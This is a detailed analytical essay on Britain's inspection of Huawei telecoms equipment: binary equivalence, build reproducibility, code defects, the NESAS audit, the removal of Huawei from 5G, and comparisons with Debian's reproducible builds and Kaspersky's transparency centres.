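The Board wrote that the link between source code and binary would normally be "a side effect of a modern software engineering process". If so, Huawei was failing at something its competitors did routinely. John Gilmore (2020), a programmer and civil liberties campaigner, singled out this claim in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, a message to a cryptography mailing list. He was generally unimpressed by the case against Huawei and described the flaws the centre had found as "typical industry-wide security issues".

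The Board's claim is hard to test because the centre inspected only Huawei's products. The Board measured them against "industry good practice" and never against a named competitor. Nobody published comparable reports on Ericsson or Nokia, so their builds may have been much better than Huawei's or only somewhat better.

The Board had good grounds for its view if it meant that a company should be able to look up exactly which code, tools and settings went into a release, but it was rather optimistic if it meant that an outsider should be able to rebuild the release elsewhere and account for every byte. The first ability is ordinary configuration management, and a firm that lacks it will struggle to repair its own products. The second is much harder to provide, and few commercial vendors offered it in 2019. Even in free software, where anyone can read the code, the work was unfinished. Volunteers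 had been working on reproducible builds for the operating system Debian since 2013 and still had packages left to fix.

Huawei fell short on both, and its record-keeping failures are damning even without a comparison. A company whose version numbers do not identify its components cannot know exactly what it is selling. The NCSC reported limited confidence that Huawei understood the content of any given build.

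A lack of skill among the inspectors cannot explain the central finding that the builds were not repeatable, because Huawei's own developers had also failed to repeat them. The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a blog post, did question the inspectors' skill. It made fun of the Board's claim that the centre had "world-class security researchers" and pointed out that good software engineers could earn more in industry. The doubt is fair, since the NCSC, which vouched for the inspectors' competence, was hardly a neutral judge.

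### What the missing match did not show

Commentators and Huawei drew very different conclusions from the 2019 report. In the Los Angeles Times' *Britain's spy agency delivers scathing assessment of security risks posed by Huawei* (2019), Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, summed up GCHQ's message as "Huawei can't write software to save their lives". Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* raised the possibility that Huawei could show the inspectors a clean version of its software and sell one with a back door. In a statement of 1 April 2019, Huawei (2019) said the report confirmed that back doors in its technology "do not exist".

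Huawei's reading is wrong. The NCSC had said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, which was a judgement about why the engineering was poor. It had not found the equipment free of back doors, and the centre could not have established that for binaries it was unable to match to the source code it had read.

Tom's Hardware was right that a substitution was possible, but the centre did not report finding one, and the failure to match was very weak evidence of one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tampered binary never matches the approved code, and that untampered builds in a disorderly company fail to match 99 times out of 100. A failed match is then almost equally likely with or without tampering, so it should raise the odds of tampering by only about one per cent. In a company whose untampered builds failed to match just once in 100 times, the same result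 would multiply those odds by 100.

Negligence explains most of what the centre found. The same disorder appeared in every product group it examined, and the disorder made Huawei's own work harder. Huawei sent the missing code ahead of schedule once it had agreed to, and its staff helped to expose the faults in the builds. However, it had supplied incomplete code for years and dismissed the centre's warnings in 2016. The Board suspected some developers of "actively working to hide bad coding practice", because of lines like the one that quietly replaced the safe copying function with the unsafe one. Programmers might write such a line to satisfy a company rule without doing the work, which is deceptive but much less serious than espionage.

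An innocent explanation only partly reassured the inspectors, because a tampered build would not have stood out while untampered ones routinely failed to match the source code.

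## Was the match ever shown, and what did it prove?

By the end of 2019 the centre had matched several of Huawei's products to their source code. In September 2020 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the engineers had "verified binary equivalence across eight product builds", compared with one the year before. The Board said this gave confidence that the centre had inspected the specific products deployed in British networks. Total Telecom's trade-press article on the same report, *GCHQ reports serious and systematic defects in Huawei software and security*, covered the defects but did not mention the eight builds.

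The matching was in addition to the centre's planned work for 2019. The engineers wrote five reports on binary equivalence that year, and the budget allowed for up to two extra staff to help. Even if the eight builds came from eight different products, that is few compared with the 42 product evaluations the centre completed that year.

### Eight builds or sixteen?

The main text of the 2020 report says that the centre had verified binary equivalence, but a later table says only that the centre "has verified that it can check" it for eight builds. The table's wording could mean that the engineers had everything they needed for a comparison but had not finished one. It is more likely that they had finished, because the Board would otherwise have had no reason to say that the work gave confidence in the deployed products.

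A year later, in June 2021, the HCSEC Oversight Board gave the same number, writing that Huawei had met the NCSC's expectations on binary equivalence for eight product builds during 2020. The two reports cover different calendar years, so taken literally they could describe sixteen builds, or they could describe the same eight twice. Neither report names the builds, and the Board gave no running total.

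Slight evidence suggests that the two sets overlap. The Board's breakdown of the centre's 30 reports from 2020 includes no separate report on binary equivalence. If all eight builds had been new, the centre would probably have written at least one, although the engineers may have included the checks in ordinary product evaluations. The published reports do not settle the question, so eight is the only safe figure.

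Huawei also promised binary equivalence for the officially released versions of all carrier products (equipment for network operators) that it sold into Britain from December 2020. The Board repeated this promise in its 2021 report, which covered events only up to the end of December 2020, but did not say whether Huawei had begun to keep it. No later report has appeared. Huawei had made a similar promise in December 2016, and the Board remarked in 2020 that strongly worded commitments dating back to a 2012 Huawei white paper had brought no "discernible improvements".

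### Why the NCSC doubted that it would last

The NCSC had advised Huawei to redesign its build process so that every ordinary release would match its source code. Huawei had instead simplified and greatly improved the builds of particular products. The Board wrote in 2020 that binary equivalence "remains a bespoke project", and the NCSC therefore had no confidence that Huawei could sustain it.

Each new version would need much of that special effort again, whereas a build process that starts from a clean machine and records everything it uses would produce the next match with hardly any extra work. The eight builds show that Huawei could produce a match when British officials were pressing for one, but they are little evidence of whether its next release would match.

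Four British operators used five versions of the 5G base station, which made the task larger still because each version needed its own match. If Huawei had updated each version four times a year (an invented figure), the centre would have needed twenty matches a year for this one product. Since one product could need several matches, eight builds might cover eight products or only two.

The NCSC wanted Huawei to supply every British operator with the same version, one that was also widely used abroad. The centre could then have benefited from inspections in other countries. Huawei said the five versions came from a global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this and could not rely on anyone else's analysis.

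In the 2020 report, the NCSC also advised that there was still "no end-to-end integrity" in the products Huawei delivered, in almost the same words as the year before. This is hard to reconcile with eight successful matches. The Board may have carried the sentence over without revising it, but it also makes sense as a description of Huawei's normal production, to which the eight builds were exceptions. The Board kept its verdict at limited assurance.

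In 2021 the Board reported progress on binary equivalence "in line with expectations", without repeating or withdrawing its earlier doubt about durability. It mentioned configuration management and the number of product versions only as issues it had raised with Huawei in previous years. It expected a new telecoms security law to provide another way to deal with such long-term problems. The public therefore never learned whether Huawei had fixed the cause of its unrepeatable builds.

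### What a match leaves out

Suppose the source code that the company gave its inspectors contained the condition that lets 7391 open every keypad lock. The inspectors could rebuild the program and get a binary identical to the company's, byte for byte, and 7391 would still open every door. The match would prove that the lock runs the code they received, but they would still have to read or test that code to find the extra condition.

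In 2019, the HCSEC Oversight Board also warned that proving the link between source code and binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security".

In June 2018 the Board asked the centre's engineers to compare two versions of the software for the 4G base station (the LTE eNodeB). Huawei had intended the later version to contain all its improvements, so it should have been better on average, and in some respects it was. It contained less duplicated code and far fewer copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, but it still appeared to be vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws. Developers had also copied files out of the library and modified them, which makes it harder to find every place that needs a repair. Elsewhere they had suppressed warnings from tools that scan code for likely mistakes.

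The engineers then analysed the binary on one of the base station's circuit boards, which handled messages from untrusted sources. They counted the program's calls to unsafe functions, such as `memcpy`, and to their safer replacements.

| Type of function | What it does | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `memcpy` and similar | Copies a given number of bytes | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11% |
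| `strcpy` and similar | Copies text until it reaches an end marker | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22% |
| `sprintf` and similar | Puts together text from words and numbers | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

An unsafe call can be harmless, for example when it copies eight bytes into a space that always holds at least eight. But Huawei's own coding standard, compulsory since 2013, banned these functions, and the Oversight Board expected particularly defensive programming on this circuit board. The outdated operating system offered little protection against programming mistakes.

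The table probably understates the problem. It leaves out indirect calls, and some of the calls to safe functions were not safe. Programmers can define a macro, a short name that the toolchain replaces with other code before compiling. The centre found macros of this form:

`#define ANOTHER_MEMCPY(dest, src, size) memcpy_s(dest, size, src, size)`

The function `memcpy_s`, one of the safer replacements, takes the size of the available space as its second argument and the number of bytes to copy as its fourth. This macro uses the number of bytes to copy for both. If a 20-byte message arrives for an 8-byte space, the function compares 20 with 20, accepts the request and writes 12 bytes too many. Anyone who counted calls by function name would record this one as safe.

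The macro `SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy` gave the unsafe function a safe name, but this could mislead only people who read the source code, because the unsafe call was still in the binary. The Board said that such redefinitions made a code auditor's job "exceptionally hard". The inspectors needed to examine the source code and the binary together, and even a perfect match between them would not have removed any of these faults.

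The critical flaws of 2019 in Huawei's fixed-access equipment lay in badly written code that handled messages from users. Huawei patched them within the agreed time, but the patch added a command that switched off the product's backup protections. In its 2020 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board called this "a complete lack of security awareness". The product had already been through Huawei's $2 billion programme to improve its engineering. A perfectly reproducible build would have let the centre prove that every operator had received the same software, including the dangerous command.

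Huawei rewrote some of the code during 2020 and had repaired all these flaws by the end of the year. The Board still found "no overall improvement" that year towards the software quality the NCSC expected. So in 2020 Huawei met expectations for matching its code to its products, but not for the quality of that code.

The matches were still useful, because a match means that what engineers learn from the source code also applies to the product. Without one, an engineer who finds a flaw in the source code cannot be sure that it affects the equipment in use, and an engineer who approves a repair cannot be sure that operators will receive it.

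### An industry audit that gave Huawei full marks

In March 2020, before the Board reported the eight builds, four auditors from the firm atsec examined how Huawei developed its base stations. The audit was part of the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), run by the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association. *GSM Association NESAS Audit Report* (Araby, Persson and colleagues, 2020) marked Huawei compliant with all 20 of the scheme's requirements.

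Two of these requirements concern builds. GSMA's *NESAS Development and Lifecycle Security Requirements* (2019) required manufacturers to compile their code with an automated tool and keep the logs. It also required all the source code, scripts and tools used in a build to come directly from a version control system, which records every change. The stated goals were a "reproducible, deterministic" build and the ability to produce the same binaries again. Huawei thus passed the requirements for build automation and control of the build environment, where the centre had found so much disorder.

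The two findings look contradictory until one compares what each team examined and when.

| | Centre's study of code quality | Centre's matching work | NESAS audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 2018 | Eight builds by the end of 2019 | 23 to 27 March 2020 |
| Subject | Two versions of the 4G base station | Eight unnamed builds | The development process for version 20B of the 4G and 5G base stations |
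| Method | Analysis of source code and a binary | Comparison of rebuilt and released binaries | Review of documents and a visit to sample working practices |
| What a good result would show | The code is well written | These binaries came from the inspected code | The manufacturer has a suitable process and follows it in the samples |

The audit came well over a year after the centre's study, so the auditors were probably looking at newer software. The NCSC acknowledged that Huawei had significantly improved the builds of specific products during 2019, and the base stations may have been among them. The 2018 faults therefore do not show that the auditors were wrong in 2020.

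The more important difference is in the method. Under GSMA's *NESAS Development and Lifecycle Assessment Methodology* (2019), a manufacturer first assessed itself, then chose an auditor from an approved list and paid for the audit. The auditor reviewed the manufacturer's documents and normally spent about four days on site, where the rules advised checking only samples. The model timetable allotted one day to four requirements, including the two on builds. One suggested test was to compare the files used in a build with those in the version control system, which might well expose leftover files like those on Huawei's machines. But the rules did not require the auditor to rebuild a released product and compare the binaries.

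Full marks are also less impressive than they sound. An audit succeeded only if the auditor judged that the manufacturer had met every requirement. The GSMA published summaries, with the manufacturer's permission, to keep a list of successful audits, so any summary on that list should show 20 out of 20. The summary also leaves out the auditor's remarks. The GSMA's template for the full, confidential report includes "version control is not applied in all cases" as an example of a remark that could accompany a compliant mark for version control.

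GSMA's scheme combines the audit with a separate evaluation, in which a laboratory tests the product against industry specifications. Under the 2019 rules, the laboratory also had to decide whether the manufacturer had used the audited process for that product. To do this, it reviewed a declaration and supporting evidence from the manufacturer. The rules allowed the manufacturer to own the laboratory.

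The audit result is therefore compatible with the NCSC's doubts. It is some evidence in Huawei's favour, because a company with a well-controlled build process should find it easier to match its source code to its binaries. But it cannot replace comparing the two, and the audit covered two product lines, whereas the NCSC was judging everything Huawei supplied to British networks.

The NCSC's later *Vendor security assessment* (2022), written for telecoms operators, was harsher. It described NESAS assessments as "private, paper-based" and unlikely to provide useful evidence about a product's security. It advised operators to choose product releases themselves, not necessarily with notice, and check how the manufacturer had developed them. It also recommended that manufacturers sell a single worldwide version of each product and publish the fingerprints of its binaries. An operator could then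 check that it had received the same software as everyone else, so evidence gathered by one customer would be useful to the others.

In 2022 the NCSC criticised the scheme "as currently defined". The GSMA has since revised it, and the GSMA's *NESAS Assessment Methodology for Vendor Development and Product Lifecycle Processes* (2025) is the third version of the audit rules, so the criticism may no longer apply in full.

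### How Huawei answered

Huawei did not publicly dispute the centre's main findings. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019), the company said it took the concerns "very seriously" and would use them to improve its engineering. It also called for common security standards across the industry.

Guo Ping, then Huawei's rotating chairman, was more combative in the company's statement of 1 April 2019. He pointed out that the centre evaluated no other manufacturer's products, and he cited assessors who had rated Huawei highly. According to Huawei, the American firm Cigital had rated Huawei above the industry average in all 12 security practices it assessed. Three other firms had examined Huawei's base stations, including their source code, and found they outperformed competitors' products on 14 indicators.

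The Board's reports lack comparisons of that kind, which could in principle show that the rest of the industry was worse. But Guo's statement does not identify the 14 indicators, the versions examined or the competitors, so nobody can compare those results with the centre's figures. Cigital's rating has the same limitation as the NESAS audit, since a company can have good security practices on the whole and still ship a bad product. Guo conceded that the improvements would be extremely difficult and take three to five years.

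After the 2020 report, a Huawei spokesperson acknowledged to the press that the transformation of its software was "in its infancy" and asked that every manufacturer face an equally demanding test. A year later, Huawei emphasised the Board's praise, quoting the words "sustained progress" and "remarkable" in a statement that appeared in Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*. The Board had used "sustained progress" to describe repairs to particular faults from earlier reports, and "remarkable" to describe the replacement and updating of outdated circuit boards during the pandemic. Total Telecom also observed that the Board had not explained exactly how Huawei's software fell short. The complaint was fair, because the 2021 report contained nothing like the detailed counts and code samples in the 2019 report.

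In 2020 the NCSC repeated its view that the defects did not result from Chinese state interference, and added that as far as it knew nobody had exploited them in Britain. The nature of the defects supports its view on interference, because a government that wanted secret access to British networks would have little reason to rely on OpenSSL flaws that had been public for years. Any other attacker could use those flaws too, so the operators had to deal with them whether or not anyone had planted them.

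## Why did the arrangement end, and did it work?

The British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks because of American sanctions, not because of the defects in Huawei's code. In January 2020, after two annual reports that offered only limited assurance, the government still allowed Huawei to supply part of those networks. It reversed that decision less than six months later, because new sanctions had made the NCSC doubt that it could vouch for Huawei's future equipment.

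### How American sanctions undercut the inspection

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. The listing covered Huawei's British company, including the centre, so some of the centre's testing tools arrived late. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2021 that the listing had affected the centre's productivity during 2020.

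Huawei and the NCSC agreed to free the centre from the listing by moving it to a separate subsidiary in November 2020. The Board called this "the only option" for keeping the centre running.

The move could not help with a second set of American rules, which affected the equipment itself. In May 2020 the United States tightened its controls on goods that foreign factories make with American technology. A chip factory in Asia that used American machines or design software could now need an American licence to supply Huawei. Ciaran Martin, then head of the NCSC, told MPs on 30 June that the change was "very different" from the 2019 listing, because Huawei could not meet its commitments without a future supply of chips. The transcript, the Defence Sub-Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020), also records the Labour MP Kevan Jones saying that Huawei had reportedly stockpiled chips and would develop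 its own technology to get around the rules.

Replacing American parts might have saved Huawei's business, but it would have made the inspectors' work harder. Even the limited assurance they could give depended on knowing the equipment already in Britain. A new chip usually needs new low-level software and sometimes a different compiler, so a base station sold under the same name could be largely a new product to the inspectors.

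According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, the NCSC feared that the new rules would affect its ability, and the centre's, to provide "sufficient assurance for some products". This judgement was about products that Huawei had yet to make, and the NCSC did not base it on any new flaw in existing products.

### From a cap to removal

On 28 January 2020 the government announced the final conclusions of its telecoms supply chain review. It classed Huawei as a high-risk vendor and barred it from the core of the 5G networks (the central systems that control them) and from sensitive places such as the areas around nuclear bases. Huawei could supply up to 35 per cent of the edge, which includes the base stations that connect to people's phones. Operators also had to follow an NCSC plan for managing the risks of Huawei's equipment, and the centre's work was part of that plan.

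Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for telecoms, defended the cap to the Defence Sub-Committee partly by arguing that a network with more suppliers is more resilient. The Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, was less comfortable, saying that nobody in government was happy to have high-risk vendors in the network and that the aim was to remove them over time.

On 14 July 2020 the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The same day, the NCSC advised them to stop buying certain Huawei products. The Oversight Board expected operators to send the centre far fewer new products to evaluate as a result.

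Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the sub-committee, had suggested to Dowden two weeks earlier that American pressure was influencing the decision. Dowden replied that the sanctions were a fact and would affect how far Britain could rely on Huawei's equipment. Both men may have been right. The United States had been pressing its allies to exclude Huawei, and when a supplier has to redesign its products in a hurry, it creates a real problem for inspectors. Nobody can know what ministers would have done without the new rules, but in January they had kept Huawei despite knowing about the defects.

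At first the policy rested on guidance that operators could legally ignore. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave operators new security duties and allowed ministers to designate a supplier as a risk and order operators to restrict or remove its equipment. The government used that power against Huawei in October 2022. Two years later, in an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024), the minister Chris Bryant told Parliament that the direction contained twelve requirements and that deadlines at the end of 2025 and 2027 remained. The security firm NCC Group writes in *Expert commentary what the cyber security resilience bill means for organisations today* that it has seen the Act's powers over suppliers used only once.

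The 2027 deadline applies to 5G, but operators also had Huawei equipment in older mobile networks and in broadband. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote in 2021 that the government still required a plan for managing that equipment, approved by the NCSC and including the centre's work. The board called the centre "an essential component" of the British strategy, and Huawei confirmed that the centre would continue as before during 2021.

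### The end of public reporting

The annual report of June 2021 appears to be the last one published. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* relays a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, who became culture secretary in September 2021, decided to shelve publication. Neither Huawei nor the government commented, and the former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith asked why the reports were not coming out. The Board's terms of reference had left distribution to the National Security Adviser, so it is unclear how a culture secretary came to decide the matter.

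The story gives no motive. A source suggested that former ministers had "let Huawei off the hook", but this is hard to reconcile with the October 2022 direction, which required operators to remove Huawei's equipment. Ministers may have thought that the new law made the reports unnecessary. The Board had predicted that the law would "fundamentally change the landscape" in which the centre worked. But the law gave the public no other source of detailed findings about the Huawei equipment that remained.

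The centre was still working in Banbury when the Telegraph published its story. Total Telecom reported that it was unclear whether anyone was still producing the annual report.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has since said that the Oversight Board's work is over and that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it, according to *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, an undated article in the telecoms trade publication TelcoTitans. The department was created in February 2023, so the statement must be later than that, but its official text and exact date have not been found.

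The Board may have written reports after 2021 that the government kept private, or it may have stopped writing them. The centre may still be evaluating products, since the end of the Board would not by itself close the centre. If it is, the public does not know who, if anyone, now commissions the yearly audit of its independence from Huawei. The phrase "departmental governance" suggests that officials now supervise whatever remains, without the operators and Huawei executives who sat on the Board.

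### The supplier powers proposed in 2026

In August 2026 the government proposed similar powers over suppliers for much of the rest of the economy, through amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). A minister could order an organisation that provides essential services to stop using a supplier's products, or to disable or remove them. The minister would have to believe that the products could create a risk to national security and that the order was necessary and proportionate. The powers would cover data centres and companies that run other firms' computer systems, as well as energy, water, transport and health.

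*UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) compares the proposal with the 2021 telecoms law, under which ministers must publicly designate a supplier as a risk before acting against it. The proposal would not require this, nor would it require ministers to send the supplier a copy of the order. Ministers could also forbid the organisation that received the order to reveal its existence.

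In other respects the proposal looks more open. Ministers would have to publish a notice of each order, which Martin says the telecoms law does not require, and tell Parliament each year how many orders they had issued and in which sectors. But the notice would not have to name the supplier. Ministers could also leave out anything they thought would harm national security or unreasonably damage someone's commercial interests. As the amendment is worded, this could include the name of the organisation that received the order.

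An order can remove equipment much faster than inspection can improve it, but it doesn't necessarily inform the public. Suppose ministers ordered three water companies to remove the same brand of pump controller. The yearly report to Parliament would count three orders in the water sector, but it would not have to name the brand or describe the fault, so a hospital using the same controller might learn nothing. The Oversight Board, by contrast, named Huawei in every report and described the defects in enough detail for other customers to ask questions.

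An amendment on the same list, from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, would have given the AI Security Institute power to inspect the most advanced AI systems, and their developers' practices, where a system posed a material risk to the security of essential services.

The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The clauses on suppliers may have changed since August.

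### Finding flaws

The centre was most successful at finding flaws. Its engineers discovered critical weaknesses that Huawei had missed, and worked out why its builds could not be repeated, which the company's own developers were struggling to do. After imposing limits on high-risk vendors, the government told Parliament that Britain knew more about Huawei and its risks "than any other country in the world" (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*). The claim is plausible given how much the centre had seen, although the government was praising its own programme.

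It is harder to say what share of the flaws the engineers found. A long list of flaws could mean that the engineers were thorough or that the code was so bad that anyone would have found many. To tell these apart, somebody would have to plant flaws in the code and count how many the engineers caught. This test would matter most for deliberate back doors, which their makers would try to hide and which worried the Intelligence and Security Committee more than poor workmanship did.

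The centre also found some flaws late. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office* records that in 2019 an MP asked about the risk of evaluating 5G equipment after operators had already deployed it. The Cabinet Office replied that the operators' commercial rollout drove the centre's plans, and declined to say which equipment the centre had evaluated because the information was commercially sensitive. Finding a flaw after deployment is still useful, but the operator then has to repair or replace equipment that its customers depend on.

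### Getting flaws fixed

Huawei fixed individual flaws fairly reliably once the centre reported them. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that in 2020 the company dealt effectively with every vulnerability the centre reported.

Progress was slower where a repair meant visiting equipment all over the country. In 2018 the Board and the operators had told Huawei that long-term reliance on an outdated operating system in its circuit boards was unacceptable. By the start of 2021 the affected boards stood as follows:

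| What had happened to the boards | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Updated or replaced by the end of 2019 | 17% |
| Dealt with during 2020 | 35% |
| Reached the end of their supported life | 23% |
| Still to be dealt with | 25% |

Huawei and the operators had therefore fixed just over half of the boards in about two and a half years. But nearly a quarter of the boards dropped out of the count because their support had ended, and the Oversight Board did not say whether operators had taken them out of service. Any still running are, if anything, a greater risk than they were before support ended.

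The causes of the flaws proved much harder to fix. One of the Board's four objectives for the centre was to help Huawei's developers improve their engineering, but after ten years of inspection the Board still saw no overall improvement in Huawei's software. It noted that the design and process problems in the centre's latest reports were similar to those in earlier ones. On the published evidence, the inspectors had enough influence to get a particular bug repaired but not to change how the company wrote software.

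Huawei's engineering programme began only at the end of 2018, and the company had said it would take three to five years, so Huawei might reasonably reply that the programme was being judged too early. That does not explain the previous eight years, when British officials were already asking for better configuration management.

### Giving assurance

The government had originally wanted assurance from the centre. The Board was most confident in 2015 and 2016, when Huawei was sending only part of its code, and it became less confident as the engineers learned more. The later verdict was better, but ministers and operators had relied on the earlier one while they were buying equipment.

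In 2021 the HCSEC Oversight Board stopped giving a level of assurance. It wrote that the centre had met its obligation to supply "assurance artefacts", meaning its reports and other evidence, but did not say whether the risks were sufficiently under control. The Board also wrote that the NCSC expected to provide better assurance if the new telecoms law worked as intended. No later report is public, so there is no way to tell whether that happened.

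The NCSC held that finding so many defects showed the model was working. This is partly right, because an inspector who publishes damaging findings about his own employer is clearly not just its mouthpiece. But as a general test it is too easy to pass, since officials would also have taken a small number of defects as a good result, a sign that the equipment was safe. A harder test is whether the findings changed what people did.

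By that test the centre did reasonably well with engineers and operators. Its findings led Huawei to send its source code again, operators to take emergency measures against critical flaws, and technicians to replace circuit boards. Its effect on the decision to keep buying from Huawei is much harder to see.

### Did inspection make Huawei respectable?

One objection to the centre is that its existence made it easier to keep a supplier that Britain should have excluded. The debate of 28 January 2020, the day the government announced the cap, gives this objection some support. Parallel Parliament's *UK Telecommunications Debate* (2020) records a Conservative MP reminding the Foreign Secretary, Dominic Raab, that the Oversight Board had reported serious and systematic problems with "no credible plan" to put them right. Raab acknowledged the flaws but answered that the Board was precisely what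 allowed Britain to strike the right balance. He was citing the existence of inspectors as a reason for confidence, despite what they had found.

This is a danger with any inspection scheme, because ministers can point to the scheme without acting on its findings. But Huawei's equipment was in BT's network for years before the centre opened, and officials had let it in for reasons of cost, law and diplomacy. Without the centre, Britain would probably have gone on using much of the same equipment while knowing less about it. The findings may also have helped persuade ministers to keep Huawei out of the core, although Dowden, in his explanation to MPs, put more weight on the Chinese state's influence over the company.

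Excluding Huawei would not have made the networks safe either. Martin told the Defence Sub-Committee that in 2018 Britain had blamed Russia for a very serious compromise of some British infrastructure. The attackers were able to move from home routers to the systems that control the network, even though no Russian company had supplied any of the equipment.

Huawei said in 2019 that its collaboration with the British government "continues to work properly". The company gave the inspectors more access than its competitors ever had to give, and it agreed to the publication of findings that damaged its reputation. It deserves some credit for this openness, which also put it at a disadvantage because buyers could read about its defects but not about Ericsson's or Nokia's. But Huawei had sent incomplete code for six years under the same arrangement, so its openness was most useful when the inspectors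 could check what it had left out.

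## How have other inspection schemes tied reviewed code to running code?

Other inspectors have had more success at matching reviewed code to running code, which the centre was unable to do for a long time. Volunteers who maintain a free operating system rebuild its binaries and compare them with the originals. Laboratories that test American voting machines build the official binary themselves. Gambling regulators keep the fingerprint of each approved program and check it against the machines in casinos. A match requires complete source code, a known toolchain, a repeatable build, and a binary that is the one in use. None of these methods secures all four conditions without help from another.

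### Rebuilding Debian

Debian is a free operating system assembled from tens of thousands of packages. Anyone can read the source code, but most people install binaries built on Debian's own machines. The Reproducible Builds project, which developed within Debian, aims to let outsiders check those binaries. Its *Definitions* requires a rebuilt binary to be identical bit for bit, a stricter standard than the equivalence the centre accepted. The stricter standard saves work because, as GNU's *Reproducible Builds* points out, even harmless differences can be hard to investigate.

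Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, a conference talk by one of the project's longest-serving contributors, describes the service that checks Debian's packages:

1. When Debian's machine builds a package, it also writes a small file recording the build environment, including the versions of the tools.
2. A separate computer reads this file, fetches those versions and installs them on a clean, minimal system.
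3. It builds the package there, isolated from everything else on the computer.
4. It compares the result, bit for bit, with the file that Debian distributes.

Huawei's build machines had neither the clean start nor the complete record. Levsen gave these results in May 2026:

| Part of Debian | Share reproduced | Source packages with a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next release, packages for ordinary PCs | 97.2% | 512 |
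| Next release, packages that suit any processor | 98.3% | 419 |
| Current release, packages for ordinary PCs | 95.6% | 803 |
| Current release, packages that suit any processor | 91.7% | 2,001 |
| Security updates to the current release, for ordinary PCs | 82.7% | 15 |

The last row covers few packages, but it is a weakness because GCHQ's specialists thought malicious code was most likely to be hidden in updates.

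A separate service run by Reproducible Builds varies the build conditions to find out which ones affect the result. In mid-2026 it reproduced 95.4 per cent of the next release's packages for ordinary PCs despite these variations. Another 3.3 per cent built but came out different, and 0.9 per cent did not build.

According to Levsen, timestamps cause most of the mismatches, followed by the names of the folders in which the builds ran. He added that the rest might include back doors. So few mismatches are left that people can realistically investigate them one by one.

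Debian took more than a decade to get this far. Levsen counts 4,347 reproducibility bugs fixed, mostly in the original software, so other users benefit too. Debian had a policy from 2017 that packages "should" be reproducible, but did not enforce it. In May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the next release if nobody can reproduce it, and holds back a new version of an existing package if the old version was reproducible and the new one is not. Gevers later added that maintainers could ask for exceptions, and older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

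Once a project has made its builds reproducible, checking them takes little more than computer time, and the checker needs no permission from whoever made the binary. Levsen asked his audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him, and appealed for more people to run rebuilding services, of which Debian then had five or six. The Reproducible Builds (2026) report for June describes a tool that installs a package only if enough independent rebuilders have confirmed it. The demonstration consults two rebuilders. Such a tool also meets the fourth condition, because the confirmed file is the one installed on the user's machine.

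Free software outside Debian often does worse. The project's report for July, Reproducible Builds (2026), summarises a study by Jens Dietrich and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases of Python packages. Two automatic tools rebuilt packages from source, and only 15.4 and 19.1 per cent of their respective rebuilds were identical to the published packages. The researchers then wrote software that uses fixed rules to recognise harmless differences. Where the source code matched, it accepted 60.2 and 78.9 per cent of the rebuilds as equivalent. The report also covers a study that tried to trace 2,984 Python packages back to their public development history. The usual method, which relies on version labels, failed for 15 per cent of them, so misleading version numbers were not unique to Huawei.

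A match between source code and a running program can also become harder to reproduce over time. In another study in the July report, Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once matched their source code exactly. They found that 83 per cent still built and 94 per cent of those still matched, so about 78 per cent of the total could be reproduced. Missing components caused three quarters of the failed builds. An inspector who may need to repeat a match years later has to keep copies of the tools and components, not just a list of their names, because they may no longer be available.

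### Compiling secret code on the company's premises

Debian's rebuilders can work anywhere because the source code is public, but inspectors of secret code usually have to visit the company. The Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky opened its first "Transparency Center" in 2018 and now lists thirteen, in cities from Bogotá to Tokyo. Visitors can compile Kaspersky's software from the source code and compare the result with the version it sells.

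Kaspersky restricts access to its Transparency Centers. It admits government regulators and business customers, but may refuse a request on security grounds. It never admits intelligence or law enforcement agencies that can carry out cyberattacks, which would presumably exclude GCHQ and therefore the NCSC. When the centres in Rome and Utrecht opened, they offered only a general overview. Security MEA's *Kaspersky expands its network of Transparency Centers* reports that visitors get read-only access and rebuild the code with help from Kaspersky's experts. Kaspersky also supplies the equipment, so visitors have to trust its toolchain to some extent.

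Despite Kaspersky's offer, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) banned the sale of the company's antivirus software in the United States and cut off updates for existing users. The public part of the decision does not discuss rebuilding, but several of the bureau's objections would apply even if the rebuilt software matched the shipped version exactly. Engineers could design weaknesses into the source code. The company could hold back updates that protect against new malware, or pass on information its software had collected about customers' computers. The indicators that determine which files the software reports to Kaspersky can change daily, so even an honest comparison could soon be out of date.

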